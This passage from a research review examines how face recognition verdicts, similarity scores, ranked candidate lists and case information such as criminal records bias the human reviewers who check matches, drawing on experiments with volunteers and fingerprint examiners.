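| Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Verdict, participants knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Verdict, participants knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
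| Verdict, participants heard only that "most" were right | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Verdict, participants heard only that "most" were right | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| Verdict wrong only on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Verdict wrong only on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

Accurate verdicts raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups hardly changed. But people who saw the verdicts still did worse on average than the system would have done alone. In the experiment with verdicts only, they got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The system got 2 wrong, so at least 12 of their mistakes came from overruling a correct verdict. They did this even though they knew the system was right 97.6% of the time.

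Participants also followed wrong verdicts. In the same experiment, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on mismatch pairs wrongly labelled "same", and by about 5 points on match pairs wrongly labelled "different". These averages come from only two pairs of each kind, but the last experiment in the series found effects in the same direction.

That experiment gave one group an unusually good chance to improve on the system. The verdicts this group saw were wrong on only eight pairs, and at least 89% of people had judged each of those pairs correctly without help. Anyone who corrected these easy mistakes and accepted every other verdict would have scored 100%. Carragher and Hancock expected the group to beat the system, but it scored 82.9% against the system's 90.5%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy fell even on easy pairs, and it fell further on hard pairs, where people had less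 reason to trust their own answer.

Adding the similarity score made no reliable difference. Participants saw a number from 0 to 1 next to the verdict and knew that 0.50 was the threshold. The score could have helped them, because the two wrong verdicts had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, which were closer to the threshold than the score of any correct verdict. Carragher and Hancock had predicted that people would overrule the system more often on such borderline pairs and gain less overall. The group with scores actually gained slightly more, but the difference between the experiments was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

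Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) repeated the main findings from these older studies in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They found that wrong verdicts from a model that was about 93% accurate lowered people's accuracy below their unaided level, and that the group's average accuracy stayed below the model's.

### Why verdicts seem to bias in one experiment and help in another

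The Maryland experiments seem to show that a verdict biases people, while Carragher and Hancock's seem to show that it helps them, mostly because the verdicts differed in how often they were right. A label unrelated to the faces can only bias reviewers, whereas an accurate verdict may bias them just as much but usually moves their answers in the right direction.

The figures from *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* can illustrate this. On match pairs, volunteers were right 72% of the time with a correct label and 66% with a wrong one. On mismatch pairs, they were right 83% of the time with a correct label and 75% with a wrong one. If p is the share of labels that are correct, and half the pairs are matches, expected accuracy is

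½ [(66 + 6p) + (75 + 8p)] = 70.5 + 7p per cent

With random labels, half are correct and expected accuracy is 74%, about the same as without labels. If the labels influenced each answer to the same degree but 97.6% of them were correct, accuracy would be about 77%. If only 20% were correct, it would be about 72%.

Carragher and Hancock's participants gained more than this formula predicts, so they must have relied on the verdicts more heavily or more selectively. Correct verdicts improved accuracy most on the pairs people found hardest, which suggests that participants were selective, but those pairs also had the most room for improvement.

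Carragher and Hancock were surprised that verdicts that were right only 54.8% of the time did not lower people's accuracy, even among those who had heard that most would be right. They took this as a sign that people can roughly judge how reliable a system is. That may be true, and people clearly did not copy every verdict, since their accuracy would then have dropped to 54.8%. But the formula also offers another explanation. When nearly half the verdicts are wrong, the gains from correct verdicts and the losses from wrong ones almost cancel out, so average accuracy could stay steady even if the verdicts influenced individual answers a good deal.

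### What happens to a false alert

Average accuracy is a poor guide for someone the system has wrongly flagged. An accurate system raises fewer false alerts, but when one occurs, the system's verdict is wrong and can only make the reviewer more likely to accept the alert.

The next table shows how often people accepted pairs when they saw no verdict and when they saw the verdict "same", and the likelihood ratio of their acceptance in each case.

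| Experiment | Match pairs accepted: no verdict / "same" | Mismatch pairs accepted: no verdict / "same" | Likelihood ratio: no verdict / "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore the label | 76% / 81% | 37% / 39% | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check each pair | 74% / 85% | 31% / 52% | 2.4 / 1.6 |
| *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* | 70% / 72% | 19% / 25% | 3.7 / 2.9 |
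| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 69% / 82% | 14% / 21% | 4.9 / 3.9 |

In all four rows of the table, people accepted more matching pairs and more mismatched pairs when told the system's verdict was "same". In three of the four, their acceptance also became weaker evidence of a match. This can happen without any loss of skill, because a reviewer who requires less resemblance accepts more doubtful pairs, and a larger share of those are mismatches than among the pairs the reviewer would have accepted anyway.

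The ratios are rough because each student in Fysh and Bindemann's study saw only three mismatch pairs with the wrong label, and the "no verdict" figures in the last two rows come from separate groups of people. But all the ratios with a verdict are above 1, so people's judgements still added some information to the system's result.

### From volunteers to operators

The participants were students, people recruited online and paid volunteers, and their answers could not get anyone stopped in the street or let a wanted person escape. Carragher and Hancock acknowledge that people who take part for a small payment may not be as careful as professionals. An operator who knows the possible consequences of a mistake might examine the faces more carefully, but might also be more afraid of overruling a correct alert and letting someone dangerous go.

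These results are also hard to apply to a live system because the verdicts were wrong so often. Half of all verdicts were wrong in the Maryland experiments, as were a quarter of the "same" and "different" labels in two of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments. People who keep seeing obvious mistakes may stop trusting the system, and Fysh and Bindemann thought this had happened to some of their students. A system that is nearly always right could therefore influence reviewers more than these experiments suggest. But live alerts can also be wrong often when few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist, and operators who have rejected a series of false alerts may become more sceptical.

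Most of the wrong verdicts were also unrealistic, because they concerned pairs that good software gets right. Carragher and Hancock's network had classified every pair correctly, and Barragan and colleagues report that a modern commercial algorithm gets none of their pairs wrong. Real false alerts involve people who look more alike. Edakoth and colleagues had volunteers judge such pairs without seeing any verdict. They warn that showing reviewers the algorithm's result could make them miss more of these errors, but they did not test this.

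## Experiments on similarity scores, rank order and candidate lists

Some systems show the reviewer the similarity score or a list of candidates ranked by score, rather than only reporting a match. This information might make reviewers more careful with doubtful cases, or it might only make them less willing to contradict the system.

### A score instead of a verdict

Mueller and colleagues compared two groups of Londoners recruited online. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score for each pair of faces, and the other 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Everyone judged the same 160 pairs, 16 of which were mismatches. They rated each pair from 1 for "definitely different" to 6 for "definitely same", first without help and then with the score or verdict on the screen.

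The researchers told both groups that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. The system made no errors on these 160 pairs, so anyone who copied it would have got them all right. Nobody got them all right, because people in both groups often overruled the system.

Scores and verdicts improved sensitivity by almost the same amount, but people who saw verdicts used a looser criterion. They required less resemblance before answering "match" than people who saw scores, so they accepted more of the mismatches. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.003). Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing users the score.

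They think that people who read "match" on nine pairs out of ten get into the habit of answering "match", whereas people who see a score can tell that some of those matches are narrow. The unaided ratings fit this idea, because the groups differed about as much in these ratings as in the ones they gave with help. The habit therefore seems to have affected people before they saw the system's answer for each pair. The unaided criterion dropped quickly and then levelled off in the verdict group, but dropped more gradually in the score group.

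However, the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies, one after the other, and did not randomly assign people to them. The verdict group already leaned strongly towards "match" in the first 40 pairs, which could be a quick effect of the verdicts or an ordinary difference between two sets of people.

Results from a third group, 111 people who judged the same pairs without hearing about any system, cast more doubt on the explanation. If the verdicts had pushed people towards "match", the verdict group should have leaned further that way than this group did. But the two groups' criteria did not differ significantly (p = 0.86), and the published statistics suggest that the people without a system leaned slightly more towards "match".

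The score group, however, leaned towards "match" significantly less than the people without a system. The scores may therefore have reduced a tendency that develops anyway when nine out of ten pairs match, while the verdicts added little or nothing to it. Mueller and colleagues come close to this interpretation when they credit the scores with reducing a bias caused by the many matching pairs, but their conclusions describe the verdict group as the one that shifted.

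The group without a system is also an imperfect comparison. Its members rated all 160 pairs for similarity before going through them again to decide which ones matched. Carragher and Hancock found that people become readier to say "same" in the second phase of a long test, even without help. On a first pass, the group without a system might have leaned less towards "match", so the verdicts may still have had some effect.

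The clearest benefit of the score was in how people changed their ratings. Mueller and colleagues divided each change by the largest change possible:

upward change = (new rating − old rating) / (6 − old rating)

downward change = (new rating − old rating) / (old rating − 1)

Someone who moved from 4 to 5 had gone half the remaining way to 6, so the change counted as 0.5. In the score group, people changed their ratings more when the system was more certain. The correlation between the average change for a pair and its score was 0.68 across match pairs and 0.63 across mismatch pairs. People in the verdict group changed their ratings as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones, so the correlations were close to zero.

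Mueller and colleagues call the verdict group relatively overconfident on borderline pairs. Every borderline verdict in this test was correct, however, so people who trusted the system less on those pairs could only lose accuracy. Such overconfidence would be dangerous with a system that makes mistakes. The experiment shows that ordinary people can interpret a score sensibly, but it could not show that seeing one helps them catch the system's errors.

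### When mismatches are rare

People tend to miss mismatches more often when mismatches are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Psychologists first studied it in visual search, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a face matching experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, which Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Other researchers have found the effect among security professionals checking identity documents.

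This need not be carelessness. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards the more common answer. In the bell-curve model, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln(number of mismatch pairs / number of match pairs) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the two kinds are equally common, c is 0. When nine pairs out of ten match, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.7 does best with a criterion of about −1.3.

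The table applies the formula to Anna, the invented reviewer who accepts 80% of match pairs and 20% of mismatch pairs when she doesn't lean towards either answer. The 41% and 88% rows come from OSAC's two examples, in which 41% of alerts are true when 10 of 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, and 88% are true when 100 are.

| Share of pairs that match | Best criterion (c) | Match pairs accepted | Mismatch pairs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
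|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.2 | 74% | 15% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 88% | −1.2 | 98% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 90% | −1.3 | 98% | 68% | 1.5 |

When 90% of pairs match, this leaning raises Anna's accuracy from 80% to about 92%, but she accepts two-thirds of the mismatches. Her confirmation of a match is then very weak evidence, even though she compares faces as well as before and no machine has influenced her. She should lean this far only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly accepting one mismatch were as bad as wrongly rejecting nine matches, her best criterion would return to 0.

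Evidence is mixed on whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Kokje and colleagues point to two studies, from 2010 and 2025, in which the frequency of mismatches made no significant difference to accuracy. Unlike those two studies, Papesh and Goldinger told people whether their answers were right. This feedback may matter because it shows people how rare mismatches are. Findings about people's response criterion are more consistent. Several studies, including the one from 2025, found that people lean towards answering "match" when most pairs match.

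Kokje and colleagues then tested the effect while showing participants a system's verdicts. Without being told the proportions, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks. They showed little bias in the balanced block but a considerable bias towards "match" in the other two.

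Overall accuracy can hide such a leaning, so Kokje and colleagues examined the mismatch pairs separately. People did worse on these than on match pairs in every block. The gap was larger in the 10% block than in the balanced one, although the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and it was not larger in the 5% block. But the 10% block had only four mismatch pairs and the 5% block only two, and each block used different faces, so one unusually easy or hard pair could have changed the result. The experiment therefore does not rule out a substantial low-prevalence effect.

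An operator who notices that most live alerts at a site are true will probably start to accept more of the false ones, while one who notices that most are false will probably reject more alerts for people the police are looking for. Operators may also misjudge the proportion of true alerts, because stopping someone usually reveals whether the alert was right, but dismissed alerts are seldom checked.

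### A score beside a verdict

Mueller's system made no mistakes, so Kokje and colleagues' last experiment is a better guide to how people use a score when the system is wrong. They used FaceNet, an openly available face recognition model that was about 93% accurate on their photographs. Each of 75 people judged 160 pairs of faces, 12 of which the model got wrong. For half of the pairs, people saw only the model's verdict, and for the other half they also saw its similarity score as a percentage.

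Showing the percentage raised people's accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the gain came from pairs on which the verdict was correct. When the verdict was wrong, people did slightly worse if they saw the percentage, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). In the researchers' statistical model, showing the percentage multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.36 when the verdict was correct and by about 0.73 when it was wrong. These two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). The percentage seems to have made people follow the verdict more closely, whether or not it was right.

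People also chose "definitely" more often when they saw the percentage, but they did not report feeling more confident when asked after each block. Accuracy was 29.2 percentage points lower on pairs with wrong verdicts than on pairs with correct ones, a far larger difference than the gain from showing the percentage.

Participants could have done better by reading the percentages carefully, because most of the wrong verdicts had scores close to the threshold. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people treat a score shown beside a verdict as support for it, but weigh the evidence when they see only a score. That would explain why their participants used the scores less critically than Mueller's did. But the two experiments also differed in the faces, the system's accuracy and what the researchers told people about it, so the explanation needs a direct test.

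Three experiments have compared scores with verdicts for single pairs of faces:

| Experiment | What people saw | Wrong verdicts | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock | Verdict, or verdict and score | 2 of 84 | No reliable difference |
| Mueller and colleagues | Verdict, or score alone | None | Same sensitivity, less leaning towards "match" |
| Kokje and colleagues | Verdict, or verdict and score | 12 of 160 | 1.13 points more accurate overall, no help when the verdict was wrong |

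None of these experiments showed people a score alone from a system that made mistakes. The case for displaying the score therefore depends on people being less inclined to answer "match" when they see it, and only Mueller's experiment found that.

The way a screen presents the score may also matter. Mueller's system treated any score above 0.3 as a match, but the researchers rescaled the displayed scores so that the threshold appeared as 0.5 and a raw score of 0.4 appeared as 0.57. They thought this would be easier to understand and noted that someone should test it. Kokje's percentages had their threshold at 60%. A match just above the threshold could therefore appear as 0.31, 0.51 or 61%, and someone who did not know the threshold might take 61% for a fairly strong match.

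Alerts make this harder because they have all passed the threshold. Under the Home Office rule for ports, for example, an operator would see only scores above 0.64, and even the lowest would look high to anyone who read it as a mark out of 1. Participants in the experiments saw the whole range, including low scores for obviously different faces, so they had something to compare a borderline score with.

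Kokje and colleagues also tested another number that a supplier might display, the system's overall accuracy. They told 94 students that the verdicts on three blocks of pairs came from three different algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy, but FaceNet produced all the verdicts. The students judged a fourth block without help.

The students did significantly better than in the unaided block when they believed the algorithm was 95% accurate or did not know its accuracy. When they believed it was 70% accurate, the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three blocks with verdicts. Wrong verdicts still misled people in all three, and accuracy was 19.3 points lower on those pairs than on pairs with correct verdicts.

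Barragan and colleagues found that stating an accuracy seemed to reduce the influence of random verdicts on people's judgments of masked faces. Kokje's experiment does not firmly support that idea, but it was not a strong test, since only 14 of the 192 pairs had a wrong verdict. The photographs were also easy to compare, because the two pictures of each person were taken minutes apart. Without help, 30 of the 94 students did better than the model.

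### Rank order in fingerprint searches

A detective who searches stored photographs gets a ranked list, and the order also hints at which candidate the system rated most similar. The most realistic evidence on rank comes from fingerprints. Examiners have long used automated systems that compare a mark from a crime scene with a database and return the most similar prints in order. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, investigated whether this order biases the examiners. Dror and Wertheim (2011) give a fuller account in a technical report for the US Department of Justice, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

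The researchers sent 23 qualified examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 crime scene marks of medium or low quality. The examiners believed they were doing ordinary casework. For each mark, some examiners received a list with the true match at the top, and others received one with the match near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. Most received a list with no match, as they usually would in real work. The examiners compared the mark with every candidate and decided whether it was a match, not a match or inconclusive, making 55,200 comparisons in total.

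Examiners failed to identify the true match in about 27% of the comparisons that included it. This rate did not differ significantly with the match's position in the list. It was 26% at the top, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom. But examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top, and they missed it more often in comparisons they made quickly. Among quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match that was lower in the list. Rank seems to have affected how much attention examiners gave a candidate, and sometimes their decision. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the link between time and errors is only a correlation.

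Examiners wrongly declared a match only 49 times, mostly with the first or second candidate. Dror and Wertheim thought that 37 of these errors might be misclicks, because the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list. The other 12 were still concentrated near the top of the list.

The candidates near the top were also the most similar to the mark, so this pattern does not prove that rank caused the mistakes. Dror and Wertheim reply that some mistakes occurred in lists where the true match was lower down, so the examiner had passed over a better candidate. But examiners missed more than a quarter of true matches anyway, and an examiner who missed one could then have chosen the most similar of the other prints, even without knowing the ranking.

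Two further experiments in the technical report complicate the findings. In one, the researchers shuffled some lists so that neither rank nor score was related to the print beside it. Examiners missed more true matches in shuffled lists than in unshuffled ones. Stretching the range of the scores made no significant difference to misses. But shuffling also gave true matches much lower scores on average, so its effect could come from the rank, the score or both.

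The last experiment varied the order, the scores and the position of the true match together. None of these had a significant overall effect on misses. Position no longer affected how long examiners looked at a candidate, but they spent longer on candidates with higher scores. Dror and Wertheim concluded that rank influences examiners more than scores do, which fits their first experiment better than their last. They noted that showing the candidates in random order would be an easy way to hide the ranking, but they did not recommend it, because an accurate ranking also helps examiners.

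These results apply only partly to faces. The examiners were experts comparing ridge patterns, and the database held the prints of only about 3,000 people, which made close lookalikes rare. But the examiners did not know they were being tested, and they believed real cases depended on their answers. None of the face matching experiments described so far had either advantage.

### Longer lists, more mistakes

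A long list also gives the reviewer more chances to pick the wrong person. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a candidate with probability f, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in a list of n candidates is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1%, the chance is about 10% for 10 candidates, 39% for 50, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200, the list length that South Wales Police used. Real figures should rise more slowly, because candidates further down look less like the suspect and are easier to reject. Even so, a reviewer who rarely accepts the wrong person in a single comparison can easily do so in a long list.

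*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) compared candidate lists of different lengths. With 100 faces, both novices and people with experience of the work chose the wrong person more often, found the right one less often, and were slower and less confident than with shorter lists. Reviewers who found the right face usually did so quickly, while those who didn't tended to guess, which led to many of the errors.

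Guessing is a particular problem when every face in the list resembles the suspect. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults, a much higher error rate than people usually have with pairs of photographs.

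### Percentages in an Italian police search

The Italian police use a system called SARI, which searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, ranked from most to least similar, with a similarity percentage for each. It never declares a match. Police officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people can do this, using a copy of the system's screens and 180 participants with no special training, most of them in their twenties.

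Participants looked at a face for five seconds and then searched for it in a list of 50 candidates. They did this for ten faces, and five of the lists contained the right person. Some participants saw no percentages, some saw them, and others saw them with an instruction to ignore them. The candidates appeared one at a time, four at a time or in a grid of six or eight (the paper gives both numbers). These combinations made nine groups of 20 people. Participants could click on a candidate to see it beside the original face.

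The table shows how often people picked someone from a list that did not contain the right person, so every pick was wrong.

| Faces on the screen | No percentages | Percentages shown | Percentages shown with an instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |

Among people who saw the faces one at a time (first row), wrong picks nearly doubled when percentages were on the screen, and were most common among those who were supposed to ignore the percentages. In the grid, however, the people who were supposed to ignore the percentages made the fewest wrong picks. Averaged over the three layouts, the percentages had no significant effect (p = 0.26), and the test of whether their effect depended on the layout was not significant either (p = 0.08).

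With only 20 people in each group, a few unusual participants could change a figure considerably. Based on the spread of results, the gap between 24% and 52% is roughly three to four times its standard error. This is weaker evidence than if the researchers had predicted only that comparison, because they expected the percentages to influence people in every layout and this gap is the largest in its row. The experiment is worth repeating with more people who view one face at a time, but it does not yet provide good evidence that telling reviewers to ignore a score makes them worse.

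Naser and colleagues suggest that trying to ignore the percentages uses up attention. People who viewed one face at a time and had to ignore the percentages opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons over the ten lists, compared with about 27 in the other two groups with that layout. The extra checking did not seem to help. Across all participants, those who opened more comparisons made slightly fewer correct decisions and slightly more wrong picks, but the correlations were weak, and people who were already struggling may have checked more often.

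The researchers recommend the grid because people who used it made fewer wrong picks overall when the right person was absent (28%, compared with about 40% in the other layouts). But among people who saw no percentages, those who viewed one face at a time made the fewest wrong picks (24%). The grid's advantage over viewing one face at a time came entirely from the groups that saw percentages, so it is as uncertain as the effect of the percentages.

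When the right person was in the list, neither the percentages nor the layout significantly affected how often participants found them. The task depended partly on memory, because the original face disappeared after five seconds unless the participant clicked to bring it back. A detective or an operator reviewing an alert can keep both images in view.

### One candidate instead of fifty

A live alert resembles the one-at-a-time layout, since the operator sees a single candidate and must accept or reject it, but the odds that the candidate is correct are very different. In Naser's experiment, half the lists contained one right answer among 50 faces, so only one candidate in a hundred was correct. In OSAC's two examples, between 41% and 88% of alerts are correct. A person searching a list should start by expecting each face to be wrong, while an operator at a busy site may have good reason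 to expect a match. The rates of wrong picks in list experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate the rates for alerts.

A live alert also gives the operator only one candidate, in effect the top of a list, so there are no lower-ranked candidates to neglect. The fingerprint results suggest that examiners look longer at the top candidate, which should help an operator notice differences. But the examiners also made most of their false identifications at the top of the list, perhaps only because the most similar prints were there. False alerts likewise tend to involve lookalikes.

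A reviewer given a list of similar faces can see that resemblance alone proves little, because another candidate may fit just as well. An operator whose alert shows only one candidate can't make that comparison and must judge from experience how much two strangers can look alike.

The evidence on scores applies most directly to alerts, because some products display a score beside the faces. A score could help an operator only by separating narrow matches from clear ones. Mueller's participants made that distinction when they saw the score without a verdict. But an alert is already a verdict, so an operator who sees a score is more like Kokje's participants, who became more certain with the score but no better at noticing when the system was wrong.

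## Experiments on case information

Information on the screen about why the police want the candidate may also influence how the reviewer compares the faces. Psychologists have mostly tested this influence on fingerprint examiners and other forensic scientists, and only recently on people comparing faces.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, gave six experienced fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each. The examiners did not know that they had judged these same pairs in real cases years before. Each examiner had called four of the pairs matches and four non-matches, and two of each kind were difficult.

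For half the pairs, the researchers added a detail that suggested the examiner's earlier answer was wrong. An examiner who had reported a match might read that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime, while one who had reported a non-match might read that the suspect had confessed.

| Earlier judgement | Added detail | Judgements changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
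| Match | Suggested a non-match | 4 of 12 |
| Non-match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Non-match | Suggested a match | 0 of 12 |

The examiners changed 4 of the 24 judgements that came with a detail (17%) and 2 of the 24 that came without one (8%). If the details had no effect, chance alone would put at least four of the six changes among the judgements with a detail about a third of the time. One examiner made three of the six changes, and two made none.

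All four changes that followed a detail were from a match to a non-match or to "cannot decide". Changing a non-match to a match is the kind of mistake that matters for a false alert, and nobody who read that a suspect had confessed made it. But 12 judgements are too few to rule it out. If a confession changed one judgement in five, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no changes in 12.

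A more dramatic story had a much larger effect. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the Madrid bombing, and asked the examiners to ignore that story. Three of the five now declared a definite non-match, and a fourth found too little information to decide. The study had no comparison group, but examiners rarely change their minds that often without prompting. The story practically told the examiners the answer, so it was far stronger than anything on an ordinary alert screen.

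The same research group tested 27 students, who declared a match between ambiguous prints 47% of the time without a story and 58% of the time after reading about violent crimes and seeing photographs of the victims. The stories made no difference with clear prints. Some of the increase could have come from the order of the test, because every student judged the prints without stories first, and Carragher and Hancock found that people become more inclined to say "same" later in a long face matching test.

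These studies show that experts can change their judgement of the same evidence when they learn something about the case. The studies are too small to show how often this happens, and they give little reason to think that an ordinary detail about the case makes an expert declare a false match.

### One DNA mixture and 17 analysts

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used a sample containing DNA from several people, taken from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had testified against other men as part of a plea bargain, and the prosecution needed evidence to support his testimony. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of these men as a source of the DNA.

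The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the testimony. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The testimony may have influenced the original analysts, but the study cannot establish that it did, because nobody gave the data and the testimony to a second group of comparable analysts. The original analysts may have had different training or followed different guidelines. Their conclusion is also in effect a single decision, and one of the 17 reached the same conclusion without the testimony. Dror and Hampikian warn that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

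The study gives better evidence of how much experts disagree about an ambiguous sample. The 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, yet they gave three different answers. When evidence is that ambiguous, outside information can more easily influence the decision. Many images from street cameras are probably as ambiguous.

Forensic scientists often have case information. According to *Biased and Biasing*, a paper on the sources of bias in the justice system, more than 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) quotes a DNA analyst in Virginia who had heard that a suspect was linked to other rapes and wrote in the laboratory notes, "Need this case to put S. away."

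### Three innocent candidates

Earlier experiments had shown that background information can make faces look more alike. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes one in which people looked at photographs of an adult and a child. People found the two faces more alike when they believed the pair were parent and child, and this belief affected their answers more than whether the pair were actually related in that way. In another experiment, people compared four suspects with a computer-generated likeness of a criminal. They thought the likeness most resembled whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random.

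In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, psychologists Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka tested whether the information in a face recognition search has a similar effect. They asked 149 adults in the United States to compare a surveillance image of a real suspect with three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates actually came from Google image searches and were all presumably innocent.

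Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7. They then picked the candidate they thought had committed the crime, or answered "none of them". They could see the two faces side by side for as long as they liked.

Everyone did this twice, with different faces. In one task, the candidates had similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84 out of 100. In the other, they had short biographies. One man had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The scores and biographies were assigned to the faces at random.

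| Information about the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of picks | Share of all participants who picked him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% | 26% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% | 23% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% | 25% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% | 29% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% | 15% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% | 13% |

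The scores clearly affected how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they picked. When given the biographies, people picked the man with convictions about twice as often as either of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.002). The biographies changed the similarity ratings by at most 0.4 points, and their overall effect on the ratings was not quite significant (p = 0.058).

This may be because participants were asked who committed the crime, and previous convictions for similar crimes are some evidence of that. Someone who found two candidates equally similar could reasonably have picked the one with the record. The ratings are therefore a better measure of whether the record changed how people saw the faces, and they suggest at most a small change. But the picks show that a reviewer who should be deciding whether two faces match may start deciding who is guilty.

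### How much the biographies can explain

The men in the score task were all White and the men in the biography task were all Black, while 69% of the participants were White. People generally find it harder to match faces of another race, and harder judgements are more open to bias. Comparing the two tasks therefore cannot show whether a biography influences people more than a score does. Comparisons within each task avoid this problem because all three candidates were the same race.

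Another weakness of the score task is that the first face on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Participants may have rated the first face higher partly because it came first. Real candidate lists also put the highest score first, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of score from that of position.

The real culprit was never among the candidates, so every pick was wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a criminal record would also help people pick the right man, or whether it changes their sensitivity or only their criterion. No group saw the faces without any information, so it is also unclear whether the record created new false matches or only moved them from one innocent man to another. In the biography task, 57% of participants picked someone, but perhaps just as many would have done so without the biographies.

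That gap matters most for a live alert, which has only one candidate. Because there is no other face to choose, a record can only make the operator more willing to accept that one, and Stewart and Kukucka did not measure that effect.

Most participants also failed the attention check, which asked them at the end to say which of six statements about the candidates were true. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake, but they kept everyone because only 21 of the 149 participants (14%) would have remained. Someone guessing at random on each statement would have an 11% chance of passing.

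A peer reviewer objected that inattentive participants undermine confidence in the results. Stewart and Kukucka replied that inattention usually makes an effect look smaller. They are right, because people who did not read the biographies had no reason to favour the man with convictions. But the size of the effect among attentive participants remains unknown. Inattention may also explain why 22 people picked the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "prison" but missed the date.

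The result also comes from only one set of faces per task, and each participant did each task only once. The candidates did not look much like the suspects, and people might rely more on a biography when the candidates are close lookalikes.

*Identifying criminals* found no sign that a criminal context makes people remember faces or bodies as more threatening than they were. In its three experiments, people looked at computer-generated faces and bodies, some of them presented as belonging to criminals, and later tried to pick them out from similar ones. Remembering a face is a different task from judging whether two photographs show the same man, but the result is a reason not to assume that any mention of crime changes what a reviewer sees.

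### A super-recogniser's opinion

In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of information, the supposed opinion of someone who had already judged the faces. They recruited 195 people online and showed them 36 short videos, each of a man walking down a corridor. After each video, a message said that a super-recogniser (a person with exceptional ability to recognise faces) had judged the next photograph to be a match, that a super-recogniser had judged it not to be a match, or, on a third of the trials, that no super-recogniser had seen the images. Participants then saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it matched.

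The super-recogniser was fictional, and the opinions were right half the time. The table gives the average results and rough estimates of sensitivity and criterion calculated from those averages.

| Super-recogniser's opinion | Match pairs called "match" | Mismatch pairs called "match" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 84% | 25% | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| None | 82% | 21% | 1.7 | −0.1 |
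| "No match" | 76% | 17% | 1.7 | 0.1 |

People told the faces apart equally well whatever they had read, but after reading "no match" they required more resemblance to call two faces a match. Reading "match" had a smaller effect, and the rise in false matches, from 21% with no opinion to 25%, was not significant. In the Maryland experiments, labels from a computer had also mainly changed how much resemblance people required.

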